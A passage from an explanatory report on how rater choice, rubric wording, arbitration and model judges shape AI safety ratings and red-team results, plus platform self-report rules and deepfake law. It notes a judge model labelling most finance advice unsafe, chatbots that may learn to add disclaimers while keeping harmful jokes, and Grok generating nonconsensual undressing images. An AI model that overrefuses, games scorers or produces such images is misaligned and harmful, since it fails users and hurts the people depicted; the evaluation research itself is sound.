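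Kumar and colleagues also adjusted the threshold on Google's Perspective API to suit different people, without retraining the classifier. Separate thresholds for individuals improved its accuracy by 86% on average, and separate thresholds for demographic groups by 22%. Much of the mismatch between the classifier and its audience evidently came from where the threshold was set. But a new threshold can't change the order of the scores, so if a classifier scores a reclaimed slur above a coded insult, no threshold will block the insult and allow the slur.

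### When few in-group raters are available

A random sample of 100 raters from the example's pool would contain about eight wheelchair users. If 75% of all wheelchair users prefer the reply that declines, an estimate based on eight of them would typically be off by √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 8), or about 15 percentage points. With a panel of three wheelchair users, the number of in-group raters per item in *ModelCitizens*, the majority would prefer the roast about 16% of the time. Reducing the typical error to 5 points would require 75 wheelchair users, or about 940 randomly recruited raters.

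Some of this error cancels out in training, because a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons and a chance error in rating one joke may not recur on the next. The error matters more when a company uses a few ratings to decide a single case or to test whether a chatbot complies with a rule.

Recruiting by quota is cheaper than waiting for in-group raters to turn up. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited US raters in roughly balanced numbers by age and ethnicity to judge the safety of chatbot conversations. After they removed careless raters, 104 people had judged all 350 conversations, whereas most projects use three to five raters per conversation. Yet only 23 of the 104 were Black and 21 were Asian. If 75% of a group holds an opinion, an estimate of that share from 23 raters will typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

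The usual panel of five comes from a pilot by Kumar and colleagues in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. After five ratings, the average for 78% of the comments had settled to within 10% of the ten-person average, so five raters were usually enough to approximate general opinion. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether five raters were enough to learn what the people targeted by the comments thought.

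Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, simulated such panels with real ratings. Their dataset, DIVE, contains judgments of 1,000 AI-generated images by 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. For each image, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then compared each panel's average with a safety threshold. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 images (at most about 6%) that the panel drawn from everyone else usually passed. The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

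An overall average can hide what happens to a minority. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, drew groups of 10 to 100 people from their data, let each group pick its favourite chatbot, and measured how much other people liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a chatbot with a lower average rating. In the US data, groups of 100 white raters made choices that suited the whole population better than the choices of 100 representative raters did, but left non-white people worse off. The ratings covered general liking, not harm, but a company that judged its pool of harm raters by average satisfaction would also overlook a minority that was worse off.

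Simulated raters can't yet replace human ones. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older model, simulate each participant. Its overall ranking of the chatbots was roughly right, but it predicted individual participants' choices much less accurately than their own earlier choices did.

### What datasets record about raters

A company can reweight ratings or pick a jury only if it knows who the raters were. PRISM has unusually detailed information about its raters. Its 1,500 participants gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, and countries of birth and residence. They also described their values and use of chatbots. DICES records the gender, ethnicity and age of the raters for its 350 US conversations. For a larger set of 990 conversations, rated in the US and India, *SimBench* (2025) lists country, age, gender and education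 as grouping variables. DIVE records raters' age, gender and ethnicity.

The rater profiles described for these three datasets do not record whether the rater has been a target of abuse, so researchers cannot use them to check whether past targets choose differently from other people. The ratings from Kumar and colleagues and *ToxiREX* both include this information, but they are judgments about online comments, not choices between chatbot replies. Fleisig and colleagues used whether a rater had been a target as one input to their predictions. They reported how much knowing whether a rater had seen toxic content helped on its own, but did not report this for having been a target.

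DIVE asked participants both "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" On average, they expected others to see more harm than they did themselves. Groups differed more in their personal views. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57 on the personal question and 0.53 on the question about others. A company that asked only about other people would therefore underestimate how much its choice of raters matters.

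In several later analyses, Rastogi and colleagues combined the two answers by keeping the higher one. This is also an aggregation rule, and it always favours the stricter answer, even when a rater finds an image harmless and only suspects that someone else would find it harmful.

*PluriHarms* (2026) collected demographic and psychological data to study why people's harm ratings differ, and warns that its findings could be misused to stereotype individuals. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, three bilingual people rated each response. The team chose raters for their lived experience of the relevant country, not for having been targets of harm. Nine of the paper's co-authors did the Korean ratings.

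Six university students aged about 20 to 25 labelled the borderline prompts in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a dataset for training safety classifiers. After a shared practice set of 30 prompts, each student labelled a separate range, about 320 prompts on average. Most prompts therefore had only one student's label, so there were no conflicting ratings to combine, and the dataset does not show where another student might have disagreed.

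Developers could publish more about their raters without creating a new format. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) already provides a field for annotators' demographics and uses DICES as an example. Whether a rater has been a target of abuse is more sensitive than demographics, and Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to recover private facts about jurors. Kumar and colleagues let participants decline any demographic question, and a company could also make a question about past abuse optional. It should ask before the rating starts, so that the ratings don't influence the answer.

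## Writing and scoring red-team rubrics

A rater who chooses between two roasts can apply any standard. A rubric gives the rater a specific question, and whoever writes that question partly determines the answer. The developer also chooses who scores the replies and how to resolve disagreements between scorers. Each of these choices can favour the target's view or an onlooker's, and readers can't tell from a published pass rate which choices were made.

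### One rubric line, written three ways

Suppose a red team is testing whether a chatbot will write a cruel roast. The rubric's question could be whether an onlooker would find the reply offensive, whether the person named would be humiliated, or whether the reply demeans someone for a disability. A "yes" means the reply fails.

The table applies each wording to five lines from roasts of Colin. The verdicts are invented, and they assume that the guests are squeamish about disability, that Colin enjoys his own jokes, and that being called an inspiration stopped bothering him years ago.

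| Line in the roast | Would an onlooker find it offensive? | Would Colin be humiliated? | Does it demean someone for a disability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about Colin's spreadsheets | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Colin's own joke about getting speeding tickets in the corridor | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The story of how Colin cried after missing a promotion | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Praise for Colin as "an inspiration" for coming to work | Pass | Pass | Fail |
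| "Colin never once stood up for us in a meeting" | Pass | Fail | Fail, if the scorer hears the pun |

Only the spreadsheet joke passes under every wording. If the scorer misses the pun, four of the five lines pass under both the onlooker question and the disability question, but a different line fails under each. Two companies could therefore report the same pass rate for chatbots that behave quite differently. A company could put all three questions in its rubric, but it would still have to decide how to combine the answers. Only the spreadsheet joke passes if a line must pass all three questions, while all five lines pass if a line fails only when all three answers are "yes".

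Testers usually make up the people in their prompts, so scorers can't ask the target whether he or she felt humiliated. Every score on the humiliation question is then a predicted-target rating for a fictional person, and the scorer has to decide how sensitive that person is to being joked about.

The disability question is about the content rather than anyone's reaction, so it is easier to apply consistently. But scorers still have to decide what "demeans" covers, and disabled people disagree about this too. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) had disabled people rate the remark "It's amazing how positive you are!" for ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 5.28 among participants in the United States and 1.63 among those in India.

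### Matching scorers to the group under attack

The most detailed evidence on differences between the people who score red-team tests is an early result from Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (*STAR*, 2024) had 225 red teamers hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot in January 2024, each time trying to make it break one rule from a company safety policy. A pool of 286 people then scored the conversations. All the participants lived in the United States. The chatbot is long out of date, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current models, but the differences between raters may well have lasted.

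Two annotators read each conversation, rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule (definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not), and explained their answers in writing. When the red teamer had targeted a racial or gender group, the annotators normally belonged to that group. The researchers also collected ratings from people outside the group for comparison.

| Rule | In-group raters who said it was broken | Out-group raters who said it was broken | *p* |
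|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Discriminatory stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The difference was significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes alone. The main text of *STAR* gives the combined figures as 45% and 30%, a gap of fifteen percentage points, but the 30% looks like a mistake. The paper's table has 39%, and its appendix has 38%. Even 39% is odd, since two groups of conversations that each have a rate of 41% should have a combined rate of 41%. The real gap is probably about four to six points.

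Some of the gap between in-group and out-group raters could also come from differences between the conversations they scored. Only 17% of these conversations had raters from both groups, while 59% had only in-group raters and 24% had only out-group raters.

These raters' position affected their judgments even though the task was prescriptive and they were applying a company's rule. One reason is that raters had to interpret words in the rules. They disagreed, for example, about whether a fictional story full of stereotypes "promotes" those stereotypes.

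The instructions may also have encouraged in-group raters to be strict. A notice for matched raters stated that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it and that they were suited to rating from their group's perspective. The guidance on written explanations allowed all annotators to mention their feelings, lived experience and personal beliefs. A company would keep this notice and guidance to learn how the group interprets its policy, but would probably leave them out if it wanted the policy applied uniformly.

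### Why a disclaimer satisfied some raters

In a sample of the written explanations, Weidinger and colleagues noticed that out-group raters more often cited a refusal or a disclaimer when they cleared a conversation. One annotator, for instance, accepted a reply that listed stereotypes because it followed each one with a warning against generalising.

The researchers did not test why this happened, but their other findings suggest an explanation. Out-group raters were also stricter in one situation, when the user said something prejudiced and the chatbot let it pass. In both cases they seem to have been judging the chatbot's attitude, because a disclaimer shows that it does not endorse the stereotype, while silence suggests that it might. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, so they may have been paying more attention to what the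 text conveyed about them, which a warning at the end does not remove.

If the office worker's chatbot writes a speech that mocks Colin's wheelchair for two minutes and closes with a sentence about respecting disabled colleagues, a scorer who looks for endorsement may pass it, even though Colin still hears the jokes. Rubric writers can prevent this confusion by specifying whether a disclaimer counts. Otherwise, a developer who trains a chatbot against lenient scorers could teach it to add more disclaimers while it keeps writing the same jokes.

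In *STAR*, in-group red teamers got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and out-group red teamers in 29%, which is not a significant difference. The paper covers only race and gender as targets, so it can't show how wheelchair users would score a roast.

### Settling disagreements

When the two annotators' ratings differed by at least two points on the four-point scale, Weidinger and colleagues brought in an arbitrator, who read the conversation and both explanations, gave a rating on the same scale and wrote a reason for it. For attacks on a group, the arbitrator also belonged to that group. The researchers kept all three ratings.

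Arbitrators usually found something to agree with on each side. In one case, the chatbot had said that not all white women are racist. One annotator thought it should not have brought up racism by white women, and another thought it should not call anyone racist because of their race or gender. The arbitrator saw merit in both but decided that the chatbot was acknowledging the user's experience and rejecting the stereotype, so it had not broken the rule. Explanations like this help whoever revises the rubric because they show which words caused the disagreement.

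However, two annotators can disagree about whether the chatbot failed without meeting the two-step threshold for arbitration, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart. A company that reports a failure rate needs another way to resolve those cases.

Such rules can have a large effect. For *DisaBench*, a Microsoft project on harms to disabled people, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested three chatbots with 175 prompts each. Two annotators, from a pool of four with experience of disability, labelled each of the 525 replies harmful or safe. They agreed on 382 replies, labelling about 67 of them harmful, and disagreed on the other 143. A fifth rater settled those, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. The first and last rows below follow from these counts.

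| What happens to the 143 disputed replies | Replies counted as harmful |
|---|---|
| All count as safe | 12.8% |
| Left out of the calculation | 17.5% |
| The fifth rater decides | 23.6% |
| All count as harmful | 40.0% |

The fifth rater was experienced in red teaming but had no lived experience of disability. Kim, Tanase and Mallon report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the harm. The project had recruited disabled annotators because outsiders overlook such harms, but it then had an outsider decide the hardest quarter of the replies. *STAR* avoids this inconsistency by using matched arbitrators.

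A disabled arbitrator would not have eliminated the disputes, though. The annotators agreed least about pity, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.09. If one wheelchair user hates being called inspiring and another finds it kind, a third can break the tie but can't show that either is wrong.

### Criteria written with the people affected

Affected people can also help decide what a rubric covers before anyone scores replies. For *DisaBench*, more than 100 disabled people took part in five workshops about how chatbots had failed them. Practitioners and disabled contributors then turned these failures into 12 categories of harm. They kept a category only if it occurred in real chatbot replies and the disabled contributors found it meaningful.

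The resulting list includes harms that a rubric about insults would miss, such as pity and replies that get worse once a user mentions a disability. In one example, someone who is afraid to leave the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A thorough answer would be polite and accurate but would probably make the fear worse. Questions like this, which don't try to provoke the chatbot, led to harmful replies in 13.9% of cases.

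The contributors' own experiences affected these results too, with each annotator giving the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. The team had no Deaf members and relied on workshop participants and published work for Deaf perspectives. It recruited those participants through a disability employee network, so people whose disabilities keep them out of work may have had little influence.

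*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) shows that communities can contribute both knowledge and preferences to a rubric. They may know whether a picture of an object from Kerala is accurate, and they may also have views about how they want to be represented. Outsiders can check the knowledge-based criteria against evidence, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give the preferences.

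*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) has experts rate chatbots' advice on abuse in which someone uses phones, trackers or online accounts to monitor or threaten another person. The experts rate the advice for accuracy, completeness and safety. The researchers, none of whom had experienced abuse by a partner, left "actionability" out of the expert rating because, they argued, only survivors could say whether someone in their situation could act on the advice. For example, advice to change every password may be correct but useless to a person whose partner checks their phone each evening.

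For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), three coders with experience or training in victim advocacy scored 250 chatbot replies by hand. The team chose not to automate judgments about matters such as empathy and victim-blaming. Even with training, the coders did not agree closely on every criterion; Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for whether a reply respected the user's voice and choices. Advocates' scores are still predictions of what a survivor would say, though they may be better than a random rater's because advocates know many survivors' situations.

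Red teaming is also opening up to people outside AI companies. A UNESCO playbook (2025), which draws on work with the organisation Humane Intelligence, presents red teaming as something non-specialists can do and uses gender-based violence as its main example.

### When a model does the scoring

Some developers now use models to write the rubric as well as to apply it. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a language model writes a separate rubric for each test prompt, based on the prompt and a description of the type of harm. A second pass checks and repairs the draft, and a model judge then scores the reply. For comparison, the researchers also told a judge to decide whether the output was "harmful", without giving it any criteria. That instruction doesn't specify harmful to whom, so the judge has to decide.

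*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with human raters on how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. When the models weren't told whose view to take, they matched white and college-educated raters best, though the racial gaps were modest. They matched men and women about equally well. Telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move its ratings further from that group's real ratings. None of the tasks used a red-team rubric.

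The choice of judge model also matters. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models answer the same six yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies, including whether a reply was safe and whether it took account of cultural cues. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice in regulated fields such as finance unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give it. The other models were much more accepting. Most models' answers about cultural sensitivity also varied when the researchers translated the same text into other languages. The study had no human raters from the affected groups, so it shows that the models disagree but not which one comes closest to those groups' judgments.

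*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) directly compares language models' ratings with those of affected people, although its models are now old. In the United States, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rated social media comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism, and four language models did the same. The table gives average scores for the ableist comments.

| Scorer | Toxicity | Ableism |
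|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |

Disabled people gave nearly the same score whether the question asked about toxicity or ableism, but the models' average rose from 6.25 for toxicity to 7.19 for ableism. A developer who changed that one word in a rubric could therefore move a model from underestimating disabled people's ratings to roughly matching or even exceeding them.

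A model's average score can also be closer to people's scores even though it ranks comments less like they do. Gemini's toxicity scores were the furthest from disabled people's on average, but its ranking of the comments was the most similar to theirs of the four models, with a correlation of 0.51. GPT-4's correlation was 0.36. GPT-4 scored the remark that autism is a gift because it "makes you smart" at 3.80, while disabled people gave it 9.67. A company could correct much of Gemini's leniency by lowering the cut-off for failure, but changing the cut-off would not fix the order in which GPT-4 ranks comments.

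Such corrections may not last. The later study by Phutane and Vashistha used some of the same comments and a scale from 0 to 10. A newer Gemini model rated the ableist comments 9.32 for ableism on average, while disabled people in the United States rated them 6.47 and disabled people in India 6.97. Within about a year, Gemini had gone from underrating ableism to overrating it. The four American models averaged 8.56 and four models developed in India averaged 6.10, so model scorers are not consistently too strict or too lenient. A company would have to compare each new scorer's ratings with those of affected people.

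Simpler classifiers did far worse on the replies in *DisaBench*. Of the replies that annotators had called harmful, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. Much of this is because the tools were built to detect other things. A hate-speech classifier isn't designed to flag pity or bad cooking advice for a blind user. A company might wrongly report the 1% as a harm rate. Kim, Tanase and Mallon deliberately released no automated judge with their benchmark.

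Some evidence is more favourable to models. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) showed more than 100 disabled people two sets of notes on ableist passages in short stories, one written by GPT-4o and the other by other disabled people. Participants agreed equally with both sets but preferred GPT-4o's, partly because its style was consistent and accessible.

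GPT-4o looks better here than in the studies of ratings, but the task was different. It is easier to agree with a clear explanation than to reach the same verdict independently. The researchers had also told the human annotators to write in the neutral tone of a spell checker and leave out personal anecdotes, which limited how much they could draw on experience. GPT-4o also wrote the stories. The result suggests that a model can help disabled reviewers by drafting explanations for them to check, which is a smaller job than scoring a rubric on its own.

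### What red teaming asks of affected people

Affected people who join a red team have to provoke insults against themselves and then read them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects on 20 people in South Korea who had attended universities outside Seoul. Graduates of these universities are stereotyped as less able. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that stereotype and scoring the results on *STAR*'s scale, with an added option for ambiguous cases, which they used for 14 of their 82 attempts.

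The 20 participants' distress rose sharply (*d* = 1.08), and they came to think that others viewed their group less favorably. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and participants described a sense of agency from protecting others like them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the distress of being the target from the distress of 45 minutes of unpleasant reading.

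The researchers warned applicants in advance, let participants stop at any time on full pay, and provided a meditation break, a debriefing and contacts for free counselling. They also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and excluded seven. The screening protected people at risk, but it also left some of the people the stereotype may have hurt most with no say in what counted as a failure. A company could offer people who are screened out a smaller role, such as commenting on the wording of a rubric without reading any chatbot replies.

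## Platform rules and laws that depend on the target's report

Scorers in a red-team test have to guess how a target would react, and the target is often fictional. Social media platforms can sometimes avoid guessing because they usually act after somebody posts the content, when the target can complain. Some have a self-report rule, under which they remove certain kinds of content only if the target reports it. If a colleague posts Colin's roast online and Colin reports it, the platform knows that he minds.

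### Meta's tiers

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In the version in force in late November 2026, Tier 1 protects everyone, including politicians and celebrities, from abuse such as calls for a person's suicide. Tier 2 adds protections for children, private adults and people known mainly for activism or journalism. Tier 3 deals with milder attacks, mostly on private individuals, and contains most of the rules that require a report from the target. Tier 4 protects only private minors.

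The table applies the policy to some invented posts about Colin, who is a private adult.

| Post about Colin | Closest category in the policy | Does Colin have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A demeaning sexual image made with AI | Derogatory sexualized content, digitally created or altered | No |
| A photo edited to enlarge and circle his nose | Image manipulated to draw negative attention to a physical feature | No |
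| "Colin never once stood up for us in a meeting" | Negative claim about character or ability | Yes |
| An AI picture of him as a racing driver | Unwanted manipulated imagery | Yes |
| Praise for him as "an inspiration" | Non-negative claim about character or ability | Yes |

Meta says it sometimes requires self-reporting because this "helps us understand that the person targeted feels bullied or harassed". The last two rows show why that information matters. A moderator can't tell from a picture of a racing driver whether Colin wanted it, and hardly any moderator would remove a compliment. But if Colin reports either post, the policy protects him from it. Jokes about his wheelchair could also break Meta's separate policy on hateful conduct, which doesn't require a report from the target.

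Under Meta's rules, private minors also have to report unwanted manipulated imagery themselves, though not insults to their character. An embarrassing but non-sexual AI picture of a 14-year-old could therefore stay up until the child complains. Meta has a separate policy on content that sexualises minors.

Meta bans some ambiguous remarks regardless of how the target takes them. In *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021), Meta executives Davis and Bhattacharyya gave the example of a woman who writes "hi slut" on a close friend's profile. They acknowledged that the friend might not mind, but Meta bans the word anyway to give everyone a minimum of safety "regardless of intent". Meta accepts that this will remove some friendly greetings, but it doesn't accept that for milder insults.

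### X's rules

X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) policy, which was still in force in June 2026, is less specific. Anyone can report a violation, but X "sometimes" needs to hear from the target before it acts. The policy doesn't list these cases, so a bystander can't know whether their report is enough for X to act.

X says that it "must always hear from the target" about posts that deliberately use a transgender person's former name or the wrong pronouns, because violations are hard to determine. Even after the target reports a post, X only makes it less visible, and only where local law requires it to. Meta also requires private adults to report claims about their gender identity themselves, but it removes posts that break its rule.

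X's *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy* explains that banter between friends could look offensive to bystanders, so in some situations X requires a report from the target or the target's authorised representative. This requirement addresses the problem that the undergraduate assistants had with jokes between friends in young people's Instagram messages.

### When waiting for a report works

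A self-report rule also respects consent. Colin doesn't have to persuade a moderator that a racing picture is harmful, and no stranger can have a joke removed on his behalf if he likes it. But the rule treats his silence as acceptance. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many targets object to a type of content, and how many of those who object see it and report it. For *N* posts,

unwanted posts left up = *N* × *q* × (1 − *s*)

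where *q* is the share of posts whose targets object and *s* is the share of those targets who report. If the platform instead removed all *N* posts without asking, it would take down *N* × (1 − *q*) posts that their targets didn't mind.

The table compares the two rules for 100 posts of each type. The first two rows are invented, and the calculation assumes that the platform acts on every report.

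| | Insults that may be banter | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Targets who object | 20 | 95 |
| Share of those who report | 50% | 20% |
| Unwanted posts left up under a self-report rule | 10 | 76 |
| Posts removed that the target didn't mind, if the platform removes everything | 80 | 5 |

For the insults, the self-report rule leads to 10 mistakes and blanket removal to 80. For the deepfakes, the self-report rule leads to 76 mistakes and blanket removal to 5. The real figures are unknown, but most people who imagined a sexual deepfake of themselves objected to it, so *q* is probably high for such content. A company therefore has good reason to wait for the target's report before removing insults, but not before removing sexual deepfakes.

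Meta's published statistics can't be used to estimate *s*. Davis and Bhattacharyya reported that people saw bullying and harassment in 14 or 15 of every 10,000 views of content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2021. That figure excluded posts that Meta could judge only with further information, such as a report from the target, whether or not anyone had reported them.

### Targets who don't report

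*Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), from the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, shows how much can depend on who reports a post. One of the two videos showed a woman confronting a transgender woman for using a women's bathroom at a US university. The caption called the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The post had about 43,000 views and nine users reported it, but the transgender woman was not one of them.

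Meta told the Board that the caption would have broken its rule on claims about gender identity if she had reported it. Because she hadn't, the Board agreed unanimously that there was no violation of the bullying policy. Her report might not have got the post removed, however, because Meta said it would have kept both videos up as newsworthy even if they had broken its rules.

The second video showed a transgender girl winning a race. Under Meta's bullying policy, minors don't normally have to report claims about their gender identity themselves to be protected from them. But Meta classed her as a voluntary public figure, which removed that protection altogether, so reporting the post herself would have made no difference. A majority of the Board accepted the classification because she had chosen to compete in a state championship. A minority objected that entering a race isn't the same as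 seeking fame.

Targets may not report content because they never see it, particularly if they don't use the platform, or because they are ashamed or afraid that a complaint will provoke more abuse. In the survey by Hakami and colleagues, many of even the worst-affected students had not reported the abuse. Reporting also takes work, especially for someone targeted by many posts. In a 2026 case listed in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman was part of a viral series of similar posts. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video.

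When several people report the same post, Meta's systems combine the reports, and the Board was concerned that the target's report could get lost. If the woman in the bathroom video had reported it along with the nine others, and Meta had picked one of the ten reports at random to represent them all, the chance of picking hers would have been 10%. Three reviews, each based on a different report, would have raised it to 30%. The Board recommended choosing the report most likely to come from the target.

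The Board also recommended letting users designate "connected accounts", such as those of trusted friends, that could report on their behalf. This would spare the target some of the work and help when a friend sees a post first. A majority of the Board still defended self-reporting in principle. They thought the bans on bullying were broad enough to catch satire and people's jokes about themselves, and that self-reporting was an appropriate way to confirm that a target felt attacked.

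In its response, *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, updated June 2025), Meta promised only to assess whether connected accounts were feasible. It said that third-party reports were technically difficult to handle and open to abuse, and that it wanted to protect banter and neutral commentary. It had also told the Board that defining how close the person reporting must be to the target would be hard. These objections are weaker if the target chooses the contact in advance, because Meta would not have to judge the relationship. However, a controlling partner could still pressure the target into choosing them, or a friend could misjudge a joke.

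Meta gives priority to reports from some US schools, but where its policy requires self-reporting, the target must still make the report. Parents can ask Meta to remove violating content on behalf of children under 13. The current policy also allows an "authorized representative" to confirm that some content is unwanted, but it does not specify how someone becomes one.

### The Board's 2026 decision on sexual deepfakes

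In June 2026 the Board returned to the problem in a case about a sexualised AI video on Instagram. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* describes how a user reported the video for impersonating a friend, and Meta kept ignoring the reports. According to the Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*, Meta assessed the video only under its rules on adult nudity and restricted it to adults. One submission in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* objected that an age limit still leaves the imagery available to a large audience. An age limit is meant to protect viewers and does little for the person depicted.

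The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026) quotes the Board's finding that such impersonations are "non-consensual by default". Under that principle, Meta would no longer treat a target's silence as acceptance, so people who hadn't agreed to a video wouldn't have to complain about it. Anyone who had agreed would have to show that they had.

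In *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, the Oversight Board says experts it consulted thought victims benefit most from fast removal and from ways to flag content that don't rely on self-reporting. The Board again asked Meta to let friends and family report, more than a year after its first request. It also recommended giving all users a reporting form that lists deepfake intimate imagery, which Meta was offering only in Texas and Florida at the time.

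### Complaints about likeness

Some complaint systems try to help targets find content they haven't seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that YouTube had introduced a tool for public figures to detect deepfakes of themselves. The person depicted can then choose whether to flag a video, and YouTube removes a flagged video unless it decides that its free expression standards protect it. So a politician who flags a satirical deepfake may well not get it removed.

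StopNCII, a free service for adults, creates a digital fingerprint of an image on the target's own device. It shares the fingerprint with participating companies, which can then block matching uploads without anyone there having to look at the image first. The service can prevent a post instead of removing it afterwards, but the target must already have the image, so it can't help someone who doesn't know that a deepfake exists.

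AI companies can also restrict the tools that make likenesses. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe how Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models that depict real people in 2025. The ban avoids the need to check consent, but it also covers people who would have agreed to be depicted. It also did not stop the models from circulating, since users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face.

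### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law signed in May 2025, prohibits sharing intimate images, real or computer-generated, without the consent of the person depicted. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of the target's request. Platforms must remove copies too, according to official advice reprinted in the Hays Post (2026).

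Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires the person depicted or an authorised representative to provide a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief good-faith statement that it was published without consent. Removal depends on consent, so the form has no question about how harmful the image is, and nobody has to predict or rate the target's distress. Some targets may still be reluctant to give their name and contact details to a site that hosts sexual images of them.

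Enforcement is at an early stage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises people to report platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act.

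The Act's removal duty applies to platforms that distribute images, not to the AI systems that create them. Most state laws target the individuals who make or share the images. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies or tools, and two of those laws dealt with distribution. Arkansas, one of the exceptions, lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.

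### Grok and the limits of complaints

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, with requests such as "put a bikini on her". Grok published the resulting images in the replies. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 6,700 images an hour. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, according to Computer Weekly. It found that people wore "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

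The Take It Down Act's removal duty was not yet in force, but it would have done little to stop Grok from generating these images. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok could produce about 320,000 in the 48 hours a platform has to remove a reported image. By the time a woman got an image of herself taken down, thousands of people might have seen it and another user might be asking for a new one.

If making the image is itself wrong, removal can limit the damage but also comes too late to undo the wrong. Ding and colleagues count creating an intimate image without consent as abuse, even before anybody shares it. The Integrity Institute describes fabricating a person's likeness without permission as a violation of autonomy, separate from the harm of a sexual depiction. Someone who counts only distress or lost opportunities as harm would disagree when only the maker ever sees the image. But Grok's replies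 were public, so most of the images were shared almost as soon as they were created.

X first stopped everyone except paying subscribers from requesting images through Grok's account. Free users could still make images through Grok's website and app and elsewhere on X. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom reported that X said it had taken measures to stop Grok's account from creating intimate images of people.

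Those measures may not have been enough. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented. An AI system usually has no information about what the person depicted wants, but in these cases the user had provided it.

### What regulators required

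The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to do more than wait for complaints. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering intimate image abuse, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

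By 14 October 2026, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X. It had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault that let users see some pornography without proving their age. In its account of the case, Ofcom says that it has gathered extensive evidence using its formal powers, but not whether it has heard from people whom Grok depicted. The Oversight Board is more open about whom it hears from. It received 658 public comments on the gender identity videos and cited some of them when it criticised self-reporting. But many public comments come from organisations or onlookers, so inviting comments isn't the same as consulting survivors.

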